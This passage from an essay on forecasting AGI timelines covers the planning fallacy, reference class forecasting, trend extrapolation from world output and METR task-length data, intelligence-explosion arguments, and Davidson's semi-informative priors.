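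A Christmas shopping study that the same three psychologists published in 2002 gives stronger evidence against forecasting from details. People asked to describe where, when and how they would shop expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who gave only a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before Christmas, so detailed planning made the forecasts worse without speeding up the shopping. In related research, students expected to finish assignments ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. They remembered finishing earlier assignments one day before the deadline too, so a forecast based on those would have worked very well.

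Friesdorf (2020), in *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, tested the full reference class forecasting procedure on personal projects in four studies with 1,425 people. Predictions were less optimistic in three of the studies. She had people recall how late they had finished relative to their original predictions, not their deadlines, because people who finish just before a deadline may or may not have planned to. In two further studies, people reported that they usually finished a little later than predicted, but knowing this did not make their next prediction less optimistic.

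In an overview for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Buehler suggests that forecasting from past cases is laborious and may be more worthwhile for large projects, such as building a subway, than for everyday tasks, such as making a sandwich. He also lists ways to improve an inside view, such as breaking a plan into smaller steps or working backward from the finish. Making an elaborate plan for Christmas shopping made people overconfident, but planners can also use details to look for what might go wrong.

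### Railways, bridges and roads

Forecasts for transport projects are often badly wrong too, even though the projects take years and employ professional forecasters. Flyvbjerg and his collaborators reviewed several hundred forecasts, none of which had used a reference class. On average, rail projects cost 44.7 percent more than forecast, after adjusting for inflation, and carried 51.4 percent fewer passengers. Cost forecasts had not improved over the 70 years covered by the data.

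A forecaster who knows these averages can correct each new forecast by the average error of its class, which leaves only the scatter around that average. Without the correction, the typical error combines the average error with the scatter, as it did for the hospital patients. The following results, calculated from Flyvbjerg's figures, show how much the correction would have helped. All errors are percentages of the forecast.

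| What people forecast | Average error | Typical error | Typical error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail passengers | −51.4 | 58.6 | 28.1 |
| Rail costs | +44.7 | 58.9 | 38.4 |
| Road costs | +20.4 | 36.2 | 29.9 |
| Bridge and tunnel costs | +33.8 | 71.0 | 62.4 |
| Road traffic | +9.5 | 45.3 | 44.3 |

Correcting for the average past error halves the typical error in rail passenger forecasts but does almost nothing for road traffic forecasts. Half of the road forecasts were off by more than 20 percent, but they erred in both directions, so there was little average error to remove. These are best-case figures, because the averages come from the same projects they correct. The gain would be smaller for new projects if their errors followed a different pattern.

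Since 2004 the British government has required planners of large transport projects to make a correction of this kind. The Department for Transport groups projects into classes and sets an uplift, a percentage to add to the estimated cost. In the class for roads, 80 percent of the 172 finished projects had overrun by 32 percent or less. Planners who estimate that a road will cost £100 million, and who will accept a one in five chance of overspending, therefore ask for £132 million. They ask for £115 million if they will accept an even chance, and £145 million if they will accept only one in ten. The planners or their funders decide how much risk to take.

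The Project Management Institute's article *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes a simplification of Kahneman's method in which forecasters compare predicted with actual costs across a class of past projects and use the difference to adjust the new estimate. The outside view only corrects the engineers' detailed estimate, so a tunnel estimated to cost twice as much as another still gets twice the budget.

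The consulting firm Ove Arup first used the uplifts in October 2004, when it reviewed plans for the second line of a tram in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated a basic cost of £255 million and added 25 percent for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Arup applied the rail uplifts and got £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80 percent chance, and concluded that the promoters had been too optimistic. Flyvbjerg described the review in 2006, before the line was built, so the example shows how planners use the method but not whether its forecast was right.

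The result depended on treating a tram as a kind of railway, which is easy to defend. Guided buses are harder to classify. The department's list puts those that run on wheels with roads and those that run on tracks with rail. At the 80 percent level, a £100 million estimate for a guided bus scheme would rise to £132 million in the road class and £157 million in the rail class. Flyvbjerg had at least tested statistically whether the projects within each class had similar risks of overrunning. For computer systems, the same guidance gives only a range of uplifts, from 10 to 200 percent, with no probability distribution.

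Buehler reports in an overview for SPSP that reference class forecasting has made forecasts for large construction projects more accurate. Flyvbjerg's 2006 figures don't show this by themselves, because they come from projects planned without the method. Comparing overruns from before and after the method was introduced would help, but the results would be hard to interpret because a budget also affects spending. Flyvbjerg warns that people in the construction business tend to use up reserves because they are there. A project might then match its raised forecast even though it could have cost less.

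Flyvbjerg attributes the errors that uplifts correct partly to honest optimism and partly to lying. Cities compete for national funds, and a city is more likely to get them if it forecasts low costs and many passengers. An uplift helps a finance ministry in either case. But where the original figures were dishonest, the outside view's success is only weak evidence that it would beat an honest inside view.

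Many managers resist such comparisons because they think their project is unlike any other. In a 2024 study of this "uniqueness bias" in 219 projects, Flyvbjerg and three colleagues found that projects perceived as more unique performed worse. This may be because managers who see nothing to compare their project with fail to learn from others' mistakes. But the correlation could also arise because some of the projects really were unusual, and unusual projects are probably harder to carry out. A manager who wrongly thinks a project is unique can usually find out by looking for similar ones, since most projects that are new to one organization use familiar technology and have been done elsewhere.

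### Forecasting tournaments and language models

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for many events, and the organizers score them once the outcomes are known. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who helped run the best-known tournaments, advises starting from the base rate and then adjusting for the details of the case.

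Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock (2016) tested the effect of training over four years of forecasting tournaments on world politics, sponsored by the American intelligence community. The training took less than an hour and covered comparison classes, another name for reference classes, along with several other topics. Trained forecasters had Brier scores 6 to 11 percent better than untrained ones. The questions were much more varied than student essays or railways, so this is encouraging evidence that the approach works outside project planning. But participants learned all the topics together, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from comparison classes. The training also encouraged people to adjust and update their forecasts, so the result doesn't show that they would have done better by ignoring the particulars of each question.

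Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested the advice about base rates separately, on AI models, in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. They gave four language models 100 yes-or-no questions, each with 38 different prompts. One prompt was a plain request for a probability. Another was an instruction to find the historical frequency of similar events before considering the details, and then to adjust for the circumstances of the case. The questions came from December 2024 and had answers by the end of that month. Examples included whether Ukraine would regain Crimea by the end of the year, and whether it would be warmer at a French airport in a week's time.

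The base-rate prompt lowered the Brier score by 0.011, about 5 percent of the models' average. In the main analysis, which adjusted for differences between questions and models and for the number of prompts tried, an effect of this size could easily have been chance. A simpler analysis showed a statistically significant improvement of 0.016, but it treated the forecasts as independent when many were answers to the same questions, so the main analysis deserves more weight. Telling models to consider several reference classes lowered the score by only 0.004.

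Schoenegger and colleagues ran a second study that added two models trained to reason before answering. In that study, combining the base-rate prompt with an instruction to think step by step made no measurable difference. Asking for Bayesian reasoning, which also starts from a prior, worsened the score by 0.030 in the first study, and a prompt written by superforecasters worsened it by 0.023 in the second.

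These results are better evidence about prompting than about base rates. A model may already consider base rates without being told to, or it may follow the instruction but choose a bad reference class. The models also dated from 2024 and were weak forecasters by current standards. Their average scores in the first study were between 0.208 and 0.227, not far below the 0.25 earned by always answering 50 percent. Newer models might use the same advice better, or need it less.

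### Rare events and distant dates

Nobody has yet tested these methods over the decades that many forecasts of AGI span. The students' tasks took days or weeks, the tournament questions usually had answers within a year or so, and the construction projects took several years. Some longer tests are under way. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the source of the 100 questions for language models, collects forecasts at eight distances, from a week to ten years, for questions based on regularly updated data. The first ten-year forecasts will come due in 2034. But these questions concern quantities with long records, such as share prices and the number of protests in Niger each month, so a good score would be only indirect evidence about an event that has never happened.

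We also can't tell from the planning fallacy which way to correct a forecast of AGI. People are too optimistic about finishing their own work, which may matter when the head of an AI company predicts what the company will build. But most people who forecast AGI are not building it. They are more like the students who predicted when somebody else would finish the computer exercise and overestimated how long it would take. Pushing every AGI date back because projects usually run late would correct a bias that many forecasters may not have.

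Correcting an average error also helps less when there is only one event to forecast. A transport department with a hundred roads can budget each one with the uplift that leaves an even chance of overspending, because savings on some roads will pay for overruns on others. It benefits from unbiased forecasts even if the individual estimates remain poor. The students who applied their past experience to the computer exercise made forecasts that were unbiased on average but individually no more accurate. With AGI there are no other cases to offset an error, so the outside view helps only if it brings that one forecast closer to the actual date.

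## Extrapolating a trend: which series, which years, which curve

A forecaster who extrapolates a trend can work from recorded data without saying which inventions AGI resembles. They still have to choose a quantity, such as the size of the world economy or the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, as well as which years to use and what kind of curve to fit. Choosing the years is much like choosing a reference class, because it means deciding which parts of the past the future will resemble.

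### World output

World output has grown by roughly 3 percent a year in recent decades. At that rate it doubles every 23 years and would be about nine times today's level by 2100. But estimates for the last ten thousand years suggest that early farming societies took roughly a thousand years to double their output, and that growth sped up enormously between then and the twentieth century. Someone who expects growth to keep speeding up will forecast far more than a ninefold rise.

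In 2020 the economist David Roodman, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, fitted a curve to estimates of output since 10,000 BCE. Leaving out random shocks, his model is

growth rate = *s* × *y*ᴮ,

where *y* is output and *s* and *B* are constants. If *B* is zero, the growth rate never changes and output rises exponentially. If *B* is above zero, growth gets faster as the economy gets larger. Roodman estimated *B* at about 0.55, which means that a fourfold rise in output slightly more than doubles the growth rate.

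With any positive *B*, output becomes infinite at a definite date:

years left = 1 / (*B* × current growth rate).

If an economy is growing at 3 percent a year, the curve reaches infinity in 61 years when *B* is 0.55, in 33 years when *B* is 1, and never when *B* is zero. An economist who knew only this year's growth rate couldn't tell which case applied.

Roodman's median date for output becoming infinite was 2047, which is earlier than the formula gives for 3 percent growth. To reach that date, the economy would have had to be growing at about 6.5 percent a year in 2019, when his data ended, which is more than twice the actual rate. So his curve fits ten thousand years of data overall but misses the last few decades. He didn't expect output to become infinite, but he thought the result was a reason to take explosive growth seriously.

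Ben Garfinkel, an Oxford researcher on AI governance, objected to both the data and the curve. The figures for most of the ten thousand years are little better than guesses. He also doubted that one equation with a few fixed constants could describe such a long and varied history. Growth might have sped up in a few separate episodes, such as the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution, with no steady acceleration in between. Radiocarbon dates suggest that farming brought a distinct speed-up in each region that adopted it. Of the alternatives to Roodman's curve, Garfinkel thought the most likely was irregular growth beneath a rough ceiling that rose a few times. If so, ancient history gives little reason to expect another acceleration soon.

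Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether *B* equals 1, but that any value above zero leads to the same kind of explosion. He also complained that people in this debate say one curve fits better than another without specifying how the errors should behave. Any curve fits any data if there are no restrictions on the errors. In a sound model, the errors should be independent of one another, and long runs of errors in the same direction suggest that the curve has the wrong shape.

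Roodman's own model did poorly on a test of this kind. Fitted to the data up to 1700, it gave only about a 10 percent chance that output would reach its actual 1820 level. Roodman accepted that growth may have come in episodes, and even that the data may be too poor for elaborate statistics to help. But he noted that episodic growth doesn't rule out an explosion. Hanson's account of separate growth modes, extended by one more mode, has the economy doubling every few weeks or days.

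The disagreement resembles the hospital's choice between a wide class and a narrow one. The last ten thousand years include several large changes in growth, so they show that such changes happen, but most of those years belong to economies very unlike ours. The decades since 1950 are well measured and more relevant, but they contain no acceleration, and world growth was faster in the 1960s than it is now. Roodman is right that a forecaster should give explosive growth some weight, but a specific date such as 2047 depends on assuming that the same process has driven growth since farming began.

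### The length of tasks that AI can do

The AI series that people most often extrapolate comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues, introduced the series, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current procedure. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time the task takes a person. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. A two-hour horizon therefore indicates how hard the task is for a person, and the model usually finishes in much less than two hours.

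Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has called METR's time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of one hour. To reach a working month, about 167 hours, the horizon has to double 7.4 times. If it doubles every seven months, which was METR's original estimate, that takes 52 months, and AI would be able to do month-long tasks in mid-2029. If it doubles every four months, which is close to the rate since 2023, that takes 30 months, and the date moves to the second half of 2027.

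These two dates come from the same series and the same kind of curve, and differ only because they use different years to find the slope. In January 2026, METR estimated the doubling time over three periods. The table uses each estimate to project forward from one hour in February 2025.

| Models used | Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 | Month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 9 hours | February 2029 |
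| Since 2023 | 131 days | 29 hours | October 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 143 hours | December 2026 |

METR published new measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could do tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. A seven-month doubling time would have predicted a horizon of eight hours by then, and a four-month doubling time 38 hours. Recent years were therefore a much better guide than the whole record, but a forecaster who used only the newest models would have overestimated the horizon by a factor of more than three.

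A working month is two doublings beyond a working week. Those doublings would be complete by the summer of 2027 at the latest rate, or in early 2028 if each took seven months. The choice of period shifted the forecast by nearly two years when the target was 7.4 doublings away, and now shifts it by about seven months.

The measurements are rough, especially for long tasks. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the human times for the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The November update added much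 longer tasks, but most of the human times for these are estimates too.

The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move a forecast date by about five months if horizons double every four months. But if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the doubling time could be wrong as well, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this. The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task set in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent and those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, which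 shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

### Whose tasks?

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check most of the answers, but ordinary work is messier. METR says models do worse on messy tasks and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. METR's series may therefore be the wrong one to extrapolate for someone who wants to know when AI could do a month of an employee's work.

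Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the difference using figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. Naam puts the horizon on such work, at an 80 percent success rate, at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively, a gap of a little over five doublings. If horizons on real work also doubled every four months, they would trail METR's by less than two years, which is a long delay but wouldn't change the general picture. Naam argues that horizons on real work are growing much more slowly than that, and that the gap is widening.

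The evidence for slower growth is thin. It covers only June to October 2026, and it relies on Naam's conversion of scores on a general index of AI ability into METR horizons, which could introduce errors. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible for anyone. The evidence that a gap exists is much stronger. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. METR's November update included a few tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR to use, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Faisal adds that the best model's attempt was "borderline above the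 bar", while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. This is progress, but two grades are too few to show which curve the progress follows.

### Steady doubling or faster

METR fits an exponential curve, which has a constant doubling time. For models released up to March 2025, the exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a set date. METR also considered an S-shaped curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off. It rejected this curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and without a slowdown, small changes in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

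*AI 2027* used a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the last. One argument for this is that a person who can manage a one-month project needs few new skills to manage a two-month one, so later doublings should be easier. Another is that better AI speeds up AI research. People disagree about whether the data show this pattern. In August 2025 GPT-5 reached a horizon of 25 minutes at 80 percent reliability, and a reader replying to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, called this strong evidence against the *AI 2027* curve, which reached four hours by the end of that year. In the same month Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The latest figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days, so doubling times have been getting shorter, though not as fast as *AI 2027*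 projected.

The readings so far can't settle which curve to use. Suppose two forecasters both start from a one-hour horizon in February 2025. The first has the horizon double every four months. The second has the first doubling take five months and each later one take 10 percent less time than the one before. For November 2026 they forecast 38 hours and 36 hours, so METR's reading of about a working week fits both. Both expect month-long tasks in 2027, within three months of each other. But the second forecaster's curve reaches infinity in April 2029, when the first forecaster expects tasks of about three working years.

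A better test is how well each curve predicts data it wasn't fitted to. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) ran this test on four measures of AI ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. It attributes the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If so, the acceleration may have come from one new method. Progress could then continue at the new pace, or slow once companies have exhausted the gains from that method, and neither outcome would mean that AI progress is following a curve that rises to infinity.

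A total can grow at an increasing rate when none of its parts does. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, looked at the combined revenue of leading AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic made up more of the total, the total's growth rate moved toward Anthropic's. Someone who extrapolated the acceleration would soon forecast faster growth than either company's.

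The shape of a curve also depends on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that every tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely more difficult. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a model improved at a constant rate, its horizon would have risen quickly through the shorter tasks and then appeared to slow down.

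Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI ability has units that each represent the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. Without such a scale, we can't say whether AI is improving exponentially. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. This is a strong objection to general claims that AI is speeding up, but a weaker one to a forecast of when AI will do month-long tasks of the kind METR uses, because that forecast is about the measured quantity itself.

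### How errors grow with distance

Any trend becomes less reliable the further a forecaster extends it. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond measured how much reliability falls in a 2016 study of 53 technologies, most of them tracked by unit cost. For each technology, they went back to a given year, extended the trend from the years just before it, and compared the forecast with what happened. The errors form a reference class for extrapolation. They show how far off such forecasts usually are, but not what a new technology will do.

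In the simplest version of their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock of typical size *σ*. If the forecaster estimates the average from *m* years of data and looks *τ* years ahead, then

typical error = *σ* × √(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

The *τ* inside the root comes from the shocks, which accumulate over the years. The *τ*²/*m* comes from error in the estimated slope, which grows with every year the trend is extended. Suppose shocks are about 10 percent a year and there are ten years of data. The forecast is typically off by about 11 percent after one year, by a factor of 1.6 after ten and by a factor of 2.2 after twenty. The two sources of error contribute equally when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data go back, and the slope is the larger source of error beyond that point.

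Farmer and Lafond found that real errors grew faster than this, because shocks in neighboring years are correlated. Once they allowed for that, the errors for all technologies followed roughly the same distribution, so a forecaster can use that distribution to put a range around a new extrapolation.

The range of forecast dates also widens with longer extrapolation in METR's data. The 95 percent interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days. If the trend starts at one-hour tasks in February 2025, AI would reach month-long tasks between April 2027 and May 2028, a range of 13 months. It would reach tasks of a working year, or about 2,000 hours, between May 2028 and December 2029, a range of 19 months. These ranges don't include uncertainty about the tasks or the shape of the curve.

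It isn't clear that METR's series belongs in Farmer and Lafond's class. At four months per doubling, the time horizon grows eightfold a year, far faster than the typical technology in their data got cheaper. They also left out technologies with no clear record of improvement. Their formula describes shocks around a constant average rate of improvement, but many people expect AI to change that rate by taking over the research that produces it.

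### When the process behind a trend changes

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that governments can't predict the effects of a new policy from past statistics alone. For years, high inflation had accompanied low unemployment, and some economists concluded that a government could create jobs by accepting more inflation. But once people expected inflation, they built it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappeared. The pattern had depended on how people behaved under the old policy. Lucas wanted economists to model what people were trying to do and the limits they faced, because those would stay the same after the policy changed. Economists call these the microfoundations of a pattern.

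In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) uses this argument, known as the Lucas critique, against outside views of AI. Humans made all the economic and technological progress on record without being able to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the way they think. An AI could use its gains to give itself more computing power and better algorithms, so Yudkowsky expects its growth to be much faster than any in the human record. On this view, a trend produced by human researchers is no guide to progress once machines do the research.

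Yudkowsky's example of the mistake is the inventor Ray Kurzweil's treatment of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil extended the related fall in the price of computation smoothly to 2045, past the date when he expected machines to match human intelligence. Yudkowsky objected that human engineers, thinking at human speed, had set the pace. If the engineers were programs running on the new chips, they would think twice as fast after each doubling in speed. In the simplest version, the next doubling would take two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, and the whole infinite series would be over in four years.

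Kurzweil's side can reasonably answer that engineers already used each generation of computers to design the next, and the curve stayed steady because the problems also got harder. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This estimate supports both sides. The steady trend depended on rapidly growing effort, so a sudden increase in effort could well make it steeper. But much of the added effort would go into solving harder problems, which the four-year calculation leaves out.

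Yudkowsky illustrates a break in a trend with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in a Chicago rackets court in December 1942. As the team pulled out a control rod in six-inch steps, the neutron level rose each time and then flattened out. Before the last step, of twelve inches, Fermi said that the level would now keep climbing, though someone who had only the graph would have expected it to flatten out again. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down after 28 minutes, a rise of about 16,000 times.

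Fermi knew better because he could calculate *k*, the average number of further neutrons each neutron produced. When *k* is below 1, each increase dies away, and when it is above 1, the reaction grows on its own. The final value was 1.0006. The doubling took two minutes only because a small share of neutrons came out late. If *k* had reached 1.0006 without them, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

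Yudkowsky uses *k* as an analogy for how much an AI gains by using its abilities to improve itself. Improvement may fizzle out, continue at about the pace of the economy, or explode, and past growth can't be used to tell which. He says that nobody understands AI as well as Fermi understood uranium, which weakens the example. Fermi's inside view deserved more trust than the graph because it rested on a tested theory of neutrons. Without such a theory, a forecaster may be right that the trend could break but have little idea when or in which direction.

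When the economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky in 2008, he complained that it is easy to invent an abstract idea that seems to explain a few great changes in history. He said people should test such an idea on ordinary cases with known outcomes, such as the growth of firms and industries, before applying it to something without precedent. Economists have tested their standard ideas about growth this way for decades, but nobody had tested Yudkowsky's. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* partly answers this complaint by proposing that each side write down its growth curve precisely enough for past events to rule it out, but it leaves most of that work to others.

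### Acceleration at Anthropic

By late 2026, researchers could begin to check whether AI was changing the process. A METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data, some of it on unreleased models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), progress on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more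 in late 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in the computation used to train models didn't explain the acceleration.

The forecaster's three choices affect this estimate too. METR got speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it analyzed the index. With models from all developers included, the speed-up was 1.4. METR suggests this figure is lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump in the spring of 2026 and an otherwise unchanged pace, but thinks the unreleased models rule that out. Lewis's objection also applies, because "twice as fast" assumes that a point on the index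 is worth as much at the top as it is lower down.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed the redactions and said that much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgment on the central question of how much of the change AI caused. That judgment deserves considerable weight, because METR took no payment and, as Mowshowitz notes, its team hadn't expected to find much acceleration. But the public evidence supports a speed-up on checkable tasks at one company more firmly than it supports the figure of two or the 80 percent.

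Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI did double the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from growth in training compute and from better algorithms. Compute was growing no faster than before, so algorithms had to supply the whole increase. For the overall pace to double, algorithmic progress would have to become three times as fast if the two had contributed equally, or 2.5 times as fast if algorithms had contributed twice as much as compute. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for doubts about the size and cause of the speed-up.

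Better algorithms require researchers' labor and computers for experiments. Cotra assumes both matter equally, so output rises with the square root of labor when the computers stay the same. Making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labor. The easiest discoveries also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra estimates that it takes about ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about twelve. The agreement is encouraging, but it depends on the assumed square root, and people's impressions of their own speed are not very reliable.

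Cotra says a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if faster research leads to better AI, which speeds up research again. This goes well beyond the measurements, which cover one year of faster progress. That year could be the start of a continuing acceleration or a single rise to a new steady pace. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind that finding. In its summary of tests on the newer Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) saw a substantial improvement on checkable tasks but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

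METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measures part of the loop directly. People had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That is a large gain from one model to a later one, and unlike the trend at Anthropic, it can't be due to changes in staff or computing budgets. But the experiment covered a single task with a number to improve, the kind of work on which AI has advanced fastest. If choosing what to work on takes up much of a researcher's time, gains like this will speed up the whole process by less.

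## Treating AGI as one more ambitious research goal

A forecaster who distrusts every available trend can ask a cruder question about how likely researchers are to succeed in any given year when they set out to build something very ambitious. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), written for Open Philanthropy, is the most explicit attempt to forecast when AGI will arrive this way.

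Davidson imagined someone who had been isolated since 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, which most people treat as the start of AI research. This person knew only how much labor and computing power the field had been using, and that nobody had built AGI yet. Davidson asked what chance they should have given, at the start of 2021, to AGI by the end of 2036, and his central answer was 8 percent. He chose 2036 because Holden Karnofsky, then the head of Open Philanthropy, had said in 2016 that transformative AI had a better than 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years.

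### One trial a year

In the simplest version of the model, each year of research is a trial, like the toss of a biased coin, with the same chance of producing AGI every time. Nobody knows how biased the coin is, so the forecaster starts with a guess and lowers it after each failure. Let *f* be the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year as it looked beforehand. After *n* failed years,

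chance of success next year = 1 / (*n* + 1/*f*).

With *f* at 1/300, the chance is 1 in 300 in the first year and 1 in 364 after 64 failures. It is as if the forecaster had already watched 300 imaginary years of research and seen one success, which Davidson calls a virtual success. The same formula pooled the eight heart patients with a wider class, but here the wider class is imaginary. With half a virtual success and the same *f*, each real failure would count double. Davidson preferred between a half and one virtual success, and the choice makes little difference when *f* is small.

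To get the chance over several years, multiply together the chances of failing in each year and subtract the result from 1. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

chance of success in the next *m* years = *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1/*f* − 1).

Setting *f* to one half gives the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to the sunrise. If we know only that the sun has risen on each of *N* days, the rule gives a chance of (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2) that it will rise tomorrow. The rule assumes that, before any observations, every chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For AGI, after 64 failed years by the end of 2020, it gives a 16/81, or about 20 percent, chance of success by the end of 2036.

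Davidson rejected this figure because, in 1956, the rule would have given AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving within a year and a 91 percent chance within ten, although anyone at the time could have known that ambitious projects rarely succeed so fast. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial. It is 83 percent with two-year trials and 99 percent with one-month trials. A forecaster can avoid both problems by first deciding how likely success is within, say, a century, and then choosing an *f* that fits the length of the trial.

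Laplace's rule has a further problem if AGI might be impossible. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 thought there was a 20 percent chance that AGI was impossible, and otherwise used *f* = 1/2. If AGI were possible, the chance of 64 years without success would have been only 1 in 65. By 2020 the forecaster would therefore be about 94 percent sure that AGI was impossible, and would give it only about a 1 percent chance of arriving by 2036. The rule gives a forecast of 20 percent only if the forecaster was certain from the start that AGI was possible.

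### Four reference classes

Davidson used four reference classes to choose *f*.

| Reference class | Cases | Suggested *f* |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 past successes, which took a median of 75 years | Above 1/3,000; about 1/300 on a cautious reading and 1/50 on an optimistic one |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | About ten efforts, with fewer than 0.5 successes expected in a decade | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions |
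| Technologies that transformed work and society | Two in all of history | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Open conjectures, of which about 1 in 170 was resolved each year | About 1/170 |

He considered the first class the most relevant, because AI is a serious field and AGI has been one of its central aims. But a list of successes shows how long success takes without showing how often fields fail. In his cautious reading, he tries to allow for this by putting the chance of success within a century at only 25 percent. The second class is a check on the method, which shouldn't predict an implausible number of breakthroughs when applied to every ambitious technology now under development. The third class sets an upper limit, since AGI can't be more likely than transformative technologies as a whole, but it has only two cases. The conjectures have the best data but resemble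 AGI the least, and their rate comes from a time when people did nearly all the proving.

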